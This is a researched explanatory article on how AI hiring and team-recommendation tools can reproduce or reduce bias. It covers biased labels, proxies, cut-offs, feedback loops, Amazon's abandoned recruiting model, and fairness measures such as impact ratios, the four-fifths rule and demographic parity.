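# Bias in AI hiring and team-composition tools, and whether they improve diversity

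## What do AI hiring and team-composition tools do, and what counts as bias in them?

AI hiring tools help employers find, screen, score and rank job applicants. Team-composition tools, or team recommenders, suggest which people should work together based on their skills, past collaborations or stated preferences. Both base their recommendations on records from workplaces that have not treated everyone alike, and critics worry that the tools will repeat that unequal treatment while their scores look neutral. Defenders answer that human recruiters are biased too, and that software could find people whom recruiters overlook. Each side can be right about a different tool or a different stage of the same hire, and they disagree partly about what "bias" means.

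In the US, 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, according to a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, the American HR professional association. The survey found that 39% used AI somewhere in HR, rising to 60% among extra-large organisations. Two papers give much higher figures. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) states that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of more than half of US firms and 94 to 98% of the Fortune 500. Both papers take these numbers from other sources, and definitions probably explain much of the difference, because an HR manager may not think of a keyword filter as AI even though it is an algorithm. Large employers also receive many applications, so the share of applicants screened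 by these tools is likely higher than the share of employers that use them.

### One application, stage by stage

Software can affect whether a graduate applies for an analyst job at a large bank. Advertising systems buy space for the job ad and select its audience, often shifting the budget towards people who click. Sourcing tools search databases of professional profiles and suggest people for a recruiter to invite. If the ad never reaches her, she may not apply, and later checks of applicants' scores won't reveal that she is missing.

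Once a candidate applies, a parser breaks her résumé into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. A matching tool then scores those fields against the job description. Older tools count keywords. Newer ones compare meaning, or ask a language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, to judge the match. The request to the model can be very simple. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each model a job posting and a candidate's profile, told it to act as a hiring manager, and had it answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

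Employers have a reason to automate this step. In a survey of over 1,000 British HR professionals, 58% of employers had seen more applications from unsuitable candidates over the past year, while 33% had seen more from suitable ones (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026, *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026*).

The bank may next send the graduate to a test. Bommasani and colleagues studied one vendor, pymetrics, whose applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the standard version a score above 0.5 means "recommend".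 On average, 41.8% of applications did not meet that threshold. The vendor also stores the results and reuses them if the same person applies through pymetrics again within 330 days, so poor results can count against an applicant at several employers.

The next stage may be a recorded interview, in which the applicant answers set questions on an online platform, in audio or video, without a live interviewer. A recruiter or software can score the recording later. Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews for three technology jobs. They also found that many applicants drop out when an employer requires a recorded interview, so this stage also changes who is in the applicant pool.

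Employers then act on the scores, which some see as "recommend" or "do not recommend" and others as a red, yellow or green mark or a ranking in five bands. Legally and in vendors' descriptions, the decision usually remains with a human, but in practice this depends on the number of applications. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They note that where there are fewer applications, earlier research found recruiters shortlisting people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18 and 31% of the time.

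An AI tool can affect the applicant pool, the scores candidates receive, the shortlist (the candidates who go forward to a human for interview or decision), who is hired, and the team they later form. A change in one of these does not necessarily change the next. Much of the confusion about whether AI "improves diversity" comes from people treating evidence about scores or shortlists as evidence about hires.

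### Tools that propose teams

Hiring software mostly scores people one at a time. Recommending people for a team is harder because each person's value depends on who else is on it. For example, a third statistician adds less than a first designer. Developers have approached this problem in three main ways.

Some team-composition tools train a model on past teams, such as co-authors on research papers, inventors on patents or film crews. The user enters the skills that a project needs, and the model returns people who resemble the members of earlier teams with those skills. Past teams are therefore the model's standard for a good team. If women seldom worked on a certain kind of project, the model has few examples in which they did.

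Other systems let people search for their own teammates. Students or employees fill in a profile, describe whom they are looking for, and receive a ranked list of possible teammates. They then send invitations, which the recipients accept or decline. The resulting teams depend on both the ranking and people's own preferences. Because people often prefer others like themselves, teams can end up segregated even when the ranking is fair.

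The newest approach is to give a language model a description of the task and a list of candidates, and ask it to propose a team. This does not require data on past teams, because the model relies on associations from its training text. Rewording the request can change the team it proposes.

### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" in these tools has two meanings, and US employment law has a doctrine for each. Both concern protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability that the law forbids employers to discriminate on.

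Bias as unequal treatment, which lawyers call disparate treatment, means that two equally good candidates fare differently because of a protected attribute. Bias as unequal outcomes, which lawyers call disparate impact, means that a rule that applies to everyone turns away more of one group than of another. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, cite an American lawsuit of each kind from 2019. In one, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a retail chain after staff at two shops told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, it sued a trucking company, alleging that a physical ability test given to both men and women had a disparate impact on women.

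Software can show either kind of bias. A résumé screener treats equally qualified applicants differently if it scores the same résumé lower when the name at the top changes. The pymetrics games contain no names or overt demographic information, yet Bommasani and colleagues found that for some positions the models recommended markedly fewer Black applicants than others. Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it, and no single applicant could point to a moment when the software treated her differently.

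People disagree about whether unequal outcomes alone count as bias. On one view, a tool that applies the same standard to everyone is unbiased, and a gap in outcomes reflects differences in schooling or experience that arose before anyone applied. Others reply that the standard itself may be poor. For example, a model may score applicants on their resemblance to current staff, which may not predict good work. US law falls between these views, since an employer can defend a practice with unequal outcomes by showing that the job requires it. Removing a gap in outcomes sometimes means treating the groups differently, which is the other kind of bias. Researchers have developed formal measures of fairness based on both ideas, and these measures can conflict.

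### Fairness, diversity and inclusion

Fairness, in either sense, describes how a process treats the people who enter it. Diversity describes the make-up of a group, such as a shortlist, workforce or team. Team researchers distinguish surface-level diversity (differences in demographic traits) from deep-level diversity (differences in skills, knowledge or attitudes). A team of five engineers from five countries who all trained in the same laboratory has high surface-level diversity but perhaps little deep-level diversity. Inclusion concerns what happens after people arrive, such as whether colleagues listen to them, share information with them and involve them in decisions, so no score at the hiring stage measures it.

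A hiring tool can recommend men and women at equal rates without making a firm more diverse. Suppose a firm of 100 people, 20 of them women, has ten new posts, and 800 men and 200 women apply. The tool shortlists 80 men and 20 women, so its selection rate, the share of a group's applicants it recommends, is 10% for both sexes. Managers then hire a tenth of each shortlisted group, or eight men and two women. The firm now has 22 women among 110 staff, which is still 20%.

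Suppose instead that the firm insists on a shortlist of 50 men and 50 women from the same pool. The shortlist is far more diverse, but the tool now advances one woman in four and one man in sixteen, which is a large gap by the outcome standard. Whether the firm should accept that gap depends on what it owes to whom, which statistics can't settle. If the firm had first attracted more women to apply, it could have had the more diverse shortlist while advancing men and women at equal rates.

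### The human baseline

A biased tool may still be an improvement on the recruiters whose work it takes over, so judging a tool requires measuring how employers treat applicants without it. The best measurements come from paired audits. In a pure paired audit, researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the responses. This is easy with software, but human recruiters might notice two identical résumés. In the field, researchers therefore vary other details too, assign the names at random, and send thousands of applications so that the other differences average out. The result is a callback gap, the difference in percentage points between the rates at which two groups are advanced.

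In the classic study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They took distinctively white and Black first names from Massachusetts birth records and checked in a street survey that people read the names as intended. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black name on one of each pair. Résumés with white names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a 50% advantage for white names that was about as large as the advantage from eight extra years of experience. Stronger credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names, a rise that chance could explain.

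Kline, Rose and Walters ran a far larger audit, published in 2022. They applied through the online portals of 108 very large US firms, sampling up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. They sent about 84,000 applications in total. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

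Later papers do not always repeat the original study's headline estimate of a 2.1-point gap in 2022. Gao and colleagues give 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation. A tool with a 2.1-point gap is level with human hiring if the benchmark is 2.1, but worse if it is 1.6. The original estimate is the safer benchmark. The fall from 50% to 9% between the two audits does not show that discrimination shrank by four fifths. The 2022 firms were much larger and contacted applicants about three times as often, which makes a similar gap in points look smaller as a proportion.

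Discrimination also varies widely between firms. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An employer deciding whether to buy a tool should therefore compare it with the employer's own record, which may be much better or much worse than the average racial gap of 2.1 points. Firms that ran their callbacks from a central office had much smaller racial gaps, so a change in human procedure could be an alternative to software.

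The 2022 figure may reflect screening software as well as human judgement, because the applications went through hiring websites that may have used such software. The gaps were similar across the outside companies that power those websites, and Kline and colleagues conclude that algorithms are unlikely to explain why some firms discriminated more than others. Software that most of the firms used could still have contributed to the average gap.

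Both audits stop at the employer's first contact, so they don't directly measure who got the job. They also detect only unequal treatment. A degree requirement or personality test that turns away more of one group applies equally to both members of a pair, so its effect doesn't show up in the callback gap. The 2022 audit was designed this way, with the researchers filling in answers that would pass wherever an employer required an assessment.

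## How does past inequality get from the training data into a recommendation?

A hiring model learns from records of past applicants. Each record contains features, such as degrees, job titles and years of experience, and a label, the past outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "was hired". During training, software adjusts the weight on each feature until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The finished model applies those weights to new applicants. If managers hired men more often, and some feature distinguishes men from women, giving that feature weight improves the fit, so the model can learn to favor men without anyone programming it to.

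Past inequality can reach a recommendation through labels that record biased decisions, proxies for protected attributes, missing outcomes for people the employer rejected, or too few examples from a group. It can also enter through feedback, when a tool's choices become its next training data. Several of these problems usually occur together, but fixing one may do nothing about another.

### Labels that record biased decisions

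Employers would like to predict who will do a job well, but they rarely have a record of that. Instead, they use data they do have, such as who got an interview, who got the job, or how managers rated their staff. A model trained to predict a human judgement learns to reproduce it, including any bias. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes this as perhaps the most important way that the choice of outcome introduces bias, and notes that managers' assessments and customers' ratings have the same problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes predicting the recruiter's interview decision as one of the usual ways to build a screening model.

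Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied to a firm in the past, and 20% of each group were strong candidates, which makes 160 strong men and 40 strong women. Managers hired half of the strong men, a quarter of the strong women and nobody else, so they hired 80 men and 10 women. The records now contain 30 strong women labeled "not hired". If managers had hired strong women at the same rate as strong men, there would be 20. Nothing in the records marks the ten extra rejections as mistakes. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes this kind of error formally. In its model, each qualified member of the disadvantaged group has a fixed chance of being recorded as unqualified, and unqualified members are never recorded as qualified.

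Researchers can't measure how much damage such labels do from real hiring records, because nobody has unbiased labels to compare them with. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, avoided this problem by adding a known amount of bias to university admissions records. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored between 4 and 20 by admissions officers, and treated those scores as the truth. They made biased copies by raising the men's scores and lowering the women's, by an average of up to 2.5 points each way. They ranked the applicants with a model trained on the biased scores, without a gender field, and looked at who would get in if the programme took the top fifth.

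The share of women in that top fifth fell steeply as the added bias grew, reaching effectively zero at 2.5 points. The average true score of the admitted group also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women. A five-point gap is very large on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17, so an ordinary employer's results would probably be less extreme. But the result shows that a model can reproduce nearly all of a bias in its labels without a field for the applicant's sex.

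### Proxies

The model in that experiment could do this because the applications were full of proxies, details that reveal a protected attribute without being one themselves. Some are obvious, such as attendance at a women's college. Most are weaker, but a model can combine hundreds of them. Isley and colleagues had converted each application's text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that a general-purpose language model produces to represent a text's meaning. They then tested how well the embeddings revealed gender. Given one random man and one random woman, a simple model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers replaced or obscured names, pronouns and other gendered words, it was still right 81.3% of the time.

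Isley and colleagues also derived how much of the bias in the labels reaches the scores. If the bias depends only on the applicant's group, the amount passed on is the gap it creates between the groups' labels, multiplied by how strongly the features reveal the group. Adding 2.5 points to men's labels and subtracting 2.5 from women's creates a five-point gap. Rewriting an application so that it appeared to come from a man instead of a woman raised the estimated probability that the applicant was male by 0.91 on average. Multiplying the two gives the male version an extra advantage of just over 4.5 points. If the features revealed nothing about gender, the model would pass on none of the bias.

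Deleting the protected attribute from the data achieves little when good proxies for it remain. *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction* (2025) reports that, in a simulation of recruitment, models without the sensitive variables gave nearly the same predictions as models trained on the complete data, if the remaining variables were closely enough correlated with the deleted ones. Proxies can also seem unrelated to the job. Li and colleagues cite a press report about an audit of one résumé screener, which found that the two features that counted most in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

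An employer could delete lacrosse from the data without losing useful information, but other proxies are real qualifications. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service, which women might do more often than men. If the labels are biased against women, a model may give public service too little weight, so women lose credit for something relevant to the decision. Deleting the feature would make this worse by removing the credit they still get.

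### Why a cut-off can enlarge the bias

Suppose the firm with 800 male and 200 female applicants trains a model on its managers' decisions, and the next applicants are exactly like the last ones. The model's two features are whether the applicant is strong and a proxy that some women have and no men do. The firm shortlists anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is above 0.3.

If every woman has the proxy, the model can tell men from women perfectly. It scores strong men 0.5, because managers hired 80 of 160, and strong women 0.25, because managers hired 10 of 40. If only half the women have the proxy, the model can't tell 20 of the strong women from the strong men. Managers hired 85 of the 180 people in that mixed group, so they all score 0.47, while the 20 strong women with the proxy still score 0.25. Applicants who aren't strong score zero in every case.

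| Women who carry the proxy | Score of strong applicants without it | Score of strong applicants with it | Shortlist | Women on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | – | 160 men, 40 women | 20% |
| Half | 0.47 | 0.25 | 160 men, 20 women | 11% |
| All | 0.50 | 0.25 | 160 men, 0 women | 0% |

Women made up 20% of the strong applicants and 11% of the people the managers hired. The score of 0.25 correctly predicts what the managers would have done, which was to hire strong women half as often as strong men. But when every woman carries the proxy, the cut-off excludes all women. A cut-off of 0.2 would have let every strong applicant through, and the shortlist would have been 20% women despite the biased labels. A small change in a setting that looks purely administrative can thus matter more than the size of the original bias.

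When half the women have the proxy, the shortlist has the same share of women as the managers' hires, but the disadvantage is distributed differently among them. Every strong woman had a one-in-four chance of being hired by the managers, whereas the model always shortlists strong women without the proxy and never shortlists equally strong women with it.

Some of the women had avoided the bias because human recruiters were inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) analyses this using the example of a recruiter who must choose between two types of candidate. One type is better, but the recruiter prefers the other and picks the better type only sometimes, for arbitrary reasons such as mood or the weather. The firm records candidates who were interviewed and passed as successes, and everyone else as failures. The model then compares how often each type is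 recorded as a success.

Suppose the better type of candidate passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%, and the model always selects the type with more successes in the recruiter's records. If the recruiter picks the better type 25% of the time, successful candidates of that type make up 15% of all picks (0.25 × 0.6), against 22.5% for the weaker type (0.75 × 0.3). The model then selects the weaker type every time, which is worse than the recruiter did. If the recruiter picks the better type 40% of the time, the figures become 24% and 18%, and the model selects the better type every time. A model trained on biased decisions can therefore be less biased than the people who made them, provided that those people were erratic enough. This happened in Cowgill's field experiment with software engineers, where the algorithm increased hiring of non-traditional candidates.

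Hiring has other properties that favour amplification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled tests that models exaggerated a bias in their data mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the outcome they were predicting. A résumé often reveals an applicant's sex but leaves their future performance very uncertain. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) adds that when successes and failures look much alike in the data, even the best possible classifier may make the same prediction for nearly everyone. For example, if every member of a group has a 45% chance of success and the cut-off is 50%, the model rejects them all.

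### Outcomes known only for the people who were hired

An employer could try to avoid these problems by predicting job performance, but it has performance records only for the people it hired. Li and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, so it has no record of how they would have done even in an interview. Pymetrics, which trains on a client's current employees, similarly has no performance records for people the client rejected.

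One common solution is to count everyone without an outcome as a failure. This brings the old decision back into the label, since a strong woman whom a biased manager rejected is labeled a failure. The alternative is to train only on people whose outcomes are known. The managers' bias then affects who is in the data, but the label itself may be fair.

This second kind of training can favour the group that suffered the discrimination. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the effect bias reversal. In a simple example, ten men and ten women have identical résumés and are equally able as groups. Managers learn something useful about each of them that nobody records, then hire the best five men but only the best two women. On average the two women will outperform the five men, because the managers held women to a higher standard. A model trained on these hires, with only résumé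 and sex as inputs, then predicts better performance from women with that résumé than from men. The more biased the managers were, the higher the women's predicted performance.

Rambachan and Roth tested the argument on records of New York police stops, simulating officers with different degrees of bias against Black people. As the simulated officers became more biased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in its high-risk half. Models that predicted whether the officer would search, or that treated everyone who wasn't searched as having no contraband, placed more Black people in that half.

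The result holds only if the managers know something relevant that is missing from the data and the employer measures performance fairly. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies, or the direction of the effect becomes unpredictable. A proxy for sex can therefore help women when the performance measure is fair, although it harms them when the measure is biased.

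These conditions probably did not hold at the company Li and colleagues studied. Recruiters had little information beyond what was in the data, and applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones, so recruiters don't seem to have been spotting unrecorded talent. The label was also partly a human judgement, since it recorded whether an interviewed applicant was eventually hired. The researchers trained a conventional model only on interviewed applicants and had it choose among later applicants in the company's archive. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters had interviewed but only 4.2% of those the model would have chosen, even though the researchers had avoided the crudest labels.

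### Too few examples, and what balancing the data can do

A group can also lose out because the training data contain few of its members. Suppose that 16 past male applicants with a certain combination of features all succeeded, and so did all four past female applicants with that combination. A careful statistician wouldn't conclude that success is certain for either sex, and would be more cautious about the women. A standard formula for this caution adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group:

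estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The men's estimate is 17/18, or 0.94, and the women's is 5/6, or 0.83. A cut-off of 0.9 would admit the men and reject the women, even though the records contain no discrimination.

O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, work through this example and argue that ordinary models behave similarly. The difference becomes negligible beyond about 30 similar cases. Even a data set with thousands of records can have fewer than that, because a model bases each prediction on the few records that resemble the new applicant, and unusual combinations of features are common. They tested the idea on subsets of two public data sets, one on income and one on reoffending. Their measure of small-sample bias correlated with how far a standard model under-predicted the outcome, at 0.56 in one set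 and 0.85 in the other. In the income data, predictions fell 17% short of the true rate for men and 25% short for women.

The formula pulls every estimate towards one half, so it also raises the estimates for small groups with poor records. With no successes in 16 cases the estimate is 0.06, and with none in four it is 0.17. This does little to help minority applicants, because employers select from the top of the range, where the formula lowers estimates.

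Unbalanced data does little harm when the labels are fair, the same features predict success in every group, and each group has enough examples. If the managers in the worked example had hired half of the strong women as well as half of the strong men, men would still outnumber women four to one in the data, but every strong applicant would score 0.5 and the shortlist would be 20% women. The results from Li and colleagues also suggest that being a minority in the data does not by itself put a group at a disadvantage. Women were about a third of the company's applicants and 34% of the people it interviewed. The conventional model raised their share to 41% but more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. The data included far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than women, which may partly explain the difference, but the study does not separate sample size from other causes.

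Training a model on equal numbers of men and women doesn't correct biased labels. Suppose the firm in the example includes each woman's record four times, so that the data contain 800 men and 800 women. Of the 160 records of strong women, 40 are now labelled "hired". That is still a quarter, so a strong woman with the proxy still scores 0.25 and misses the cut-off. Collecting real records of 600 more women would help with the small-sample problem, but if the same managers had judged them, the score would stay near 0.25, with less random variation. To change the score, the firm would have to change the labels, or give the records of hired women extra weight on the assumption that managers had wrongly rejected others like them.

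### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known biased hiring model is one that Amazon built and abandoned. The public account comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh developed software to score job candidates from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

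By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common technical skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those particular terms, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

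According to Dastin's sources, Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin's report identifies no applicant who lost a job because of the tool, although people often retell it as the story of a company whose AI rejected women.

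The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Reuters linked the bias to the shortage of women among past applicants. That shortage could explain the bias if the models scored résumés by their resemblance to earlier ones, since "women's" would be a rare term. If the models predicted who was hired, the shortage alone wouldn't make the word lower an applicant's score, and biased hiring decisions would be the more natural explanation. Reuters did not report what the models were trained to predict.

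Isley and colleagues propose another explanation, which doesn't require biased labels or a shortage of women. If a model lacks information about a trait that matters for the job and is more common in one sex, it may use signs of sex as a substitute. Something like this seems to have happened in their own data before they added any bias. The model scored the male version of an application about 0.6 points below the female version, with wide uncertainty, although the admissions officers' scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers accounted for qualifications. In that case, the problem came from the limited information the model could extract from the applications, so cleaning the labels would not have fixed it.

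### Feedback

A model that an employer periodically retrains learns partly from the results of its own recommendations. Candidates it recommends may be hired and add new outcomes to the training data, while those it rejects add none. If the model is wrong about a group and rejects all its members, it never receives the evidence that would correct it.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated this process with two models. The first started with a representative sample, and the second with a sample that contained no successful members of a group making up 15% of the population. The second model rejected everyone in that group in every round of retraining. On the data that each model had collected, the second scored 0.811 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), slightly above the first model's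 0.795. On the whole population, it scored only 0.660, against 0.756. An employer that tests a tool only on the people the tool selected could therefore mistake the worse model for the better one.

A group can be excluded even if the sample starts out good. In another simulation, Chien and colleagues changed the approval threshold only in the first period, and the group dropped out of the data and never came back. A firm that raises its cut-off during a hiring slowdown could permanently exclude people in the same way.

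Feedback loops can also work through people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how low admission rates may discourage members of a group from applying, until the group disappears from the applicant pool. The selection rate for those who still apply might look normal. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) mathematically models another loop, in which new hires judge the next candidates and favour those like themselves. Human review should in principle interrupt a loop, but reviewers may simply agree with the tool. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports on University of Washington research in which people followed biased AI recommendations up to nine times in ten.

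Retraining does not always worsen inequality. In a 2021 draft of their study, Li and colleagues compared a model trained once with a model that they kept updating with the outcomes of people it had selected. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 2% of the first model's choices and 5% of the second's, compared with 10% of human recruiters' choices. The recruiters' decisions gave the updated model some help, because it received outcomes only for people they had also interviewed. A tool that controlled the interviews by itself would lack this help, unless its designers made it try out some candidates for whom its predictions were uncertain.

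### Associations from general text

Language models can bring in associations from outside hiring, because they first learn to predict words in an enormous collection of text. If that text refers to nurses as "she" and engineers as "he" more often than the reverse, a model predicts words more accurately by reproducing the pattern. It learns to associate first names, colleges and hobbies with jobs, and with each other, in the same way.

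These associations can reach a recommendation in two ways. An employer may use a language model's embeddings as features and train its own model on its hiring records. The proxies then come from general text and the preference from the employer's labels, as in the admissions experiment. The employer may instead ask a language model whether a candidate deserves an interview. This requires no hiring records, so any preference must come from the language model's training text, the wording of the request, or the later stage of training in which developers reward some kinds of answer over others.

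The bias in a model's recommendations can differ from past discrimination. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which An and colleagues found that leading models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Amazon found the opposite gender preference in its own tool, so employers can't predict the direction of a language model's bias from the history of their industry.

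## How is fairness measured in these tools?

Employers can't tell from history which groups a given tool favors, so they and outside auditors have to measure its effect on applicants. They can choose among several measures, and a tool that passes one may fail another.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer judges 50 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. A screening tool selects exactly those 80 people. The tool is perfectly fair by some measures but puts women at a serious disadvantage by others.

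### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measures compare how often the tool selects people from each group:

selection rate = people selected from the group / applicants from the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

In the example, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool fails this rule even though it selected every woman the employer considered qualified. The agencies may also act on smaller gaps that are significant both statistically and in practice.

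A low ratio can also arise by chance, so auditors often add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the following statistic is at least 1.96:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group with the highest rate, and s₂ is that of the group of interest. n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the example, p is 0.4 and z is 2.9, so the difference in selection rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

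If the tool had instead selected five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would still be 0.6 but z would be only 0.9. With so few applicants, the ratio is unreliable on its own. Even if a tool gave each of ten men and ten women a 50% chance of selection, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher would be below 0.8 in 56% of cases. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups did not differ. When there are very many applicants, z can be high even though the gap is small. For example, with 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 48%, z is 2.8, but the ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the gap important.

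The ratio of selection rates also depends heavily on how selective the tool is. If it selects 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is a high 0.95, even though the tool rejects women twice as often as men. If it selects 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75, even though the gap is only half a percentage point.

The impact ratio is attractive mainly because an auditor needs to know only who applied, which group they belong to and who got through. The same calculation works for a human recruiter, a keyword filter or a vendor's secret model, and it doesn't require agreement on who was qualified. Regulators have also used it for AI tools. *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, discussed how existing rules on adverse impact may apply to them. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools that haven't had a bias audit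 in the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires these audits to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity.

The main objection to using a ratio is that it doesn't show why the groups' rates differ. The US government now makes this objection too. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, saying they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The underlying opinion, by the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), would require a plaintiff to show that the employment practice itself caused the gap, and that the employer could have used an equally effective practice with a smaller gap. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines that contain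 the four-fifths rule, with a final rule projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the plan went to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would remove an official threshold, but the ban on unjustified disparate impact is in a statute, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce.

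### What equal selection rates would require

Demographic parity is stricter than the four-fifths rule, because it requires an impact ratio of exactly 1:

P(selected | man) = P(selected | woman)

P(selected | man) is the probability that the tool selects an applicant, given that the applicant is a man. The employer in the example could reach demographic parity by selecting fewer men, more women, or both. The table is based on the assumption that the tool always selects qualified applicants first.

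| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Qualified men selected | Qualified women selected | Unqualified women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 of 50 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 |

If the employer has only 80 interview places, demographic parity requires it to turn away ten men it considers qualified and interview ten women it considers unqualified. With 100 places, it could interview all the men it considers qualified, but it would also have to interview 20 women it considers unqualified. The four-fifths rule is less strict, and interviewing 50 men and 40 women, for example, would satisfy it.

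In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified men and unqualified women, as long as it chose the same percentage of each group. This could happen without ill will if the tool had little data on women and chose among them almost at random. Second, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever different shares of the groups are qualified, as in the first row of the table.

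Both objections depend on knowing who is qualified. Demographic parity can be measured without that knowledge, so biased records of past decisions can't distort it, and this is an advantage in hiring. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

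Demographic parity also leaves the applicant pool as it is. If women are 20% of applicants, they will be 20% of the shortlist. Equal selection, by contrast, requires the shortlist to hold equal numbers from each group:

P(woman | selected) = P(man | selected)

In the example, the two rules give the same result because equal numbers of men and women applied. They differ for the firm that shortlisted 50 men and 50 women from a pool of 800 men and 200 women. That firm met equal selection, but the men's impact ratio was only 0.25. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) describes how a tool meets equal selection by setting a separate cut-off score for each sex, with a lower one for the sex with fewer applicants.

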